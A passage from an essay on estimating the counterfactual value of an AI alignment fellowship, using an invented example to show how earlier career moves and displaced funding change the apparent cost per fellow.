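The fellowship may also have changed when people moved into alignment. If all 15 fellows would have moved eventually, but 10 did so two years sooner, the program bought 20 extra years of alignment work at $435,000 a year. The table would show this as no effect. And if half the fellows already had other funding, around $4.35 million effectively freed up money for their universities and advisers to spend on other things, which might have included some safety research.

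Papers, biographies and job pages can give a reasonable estimate of A. Nobody has measured B. In the invented example, whether the figure is $1.74 million or $8.7 million depends on what four people would have done if Open Philanthropy had turned them down.
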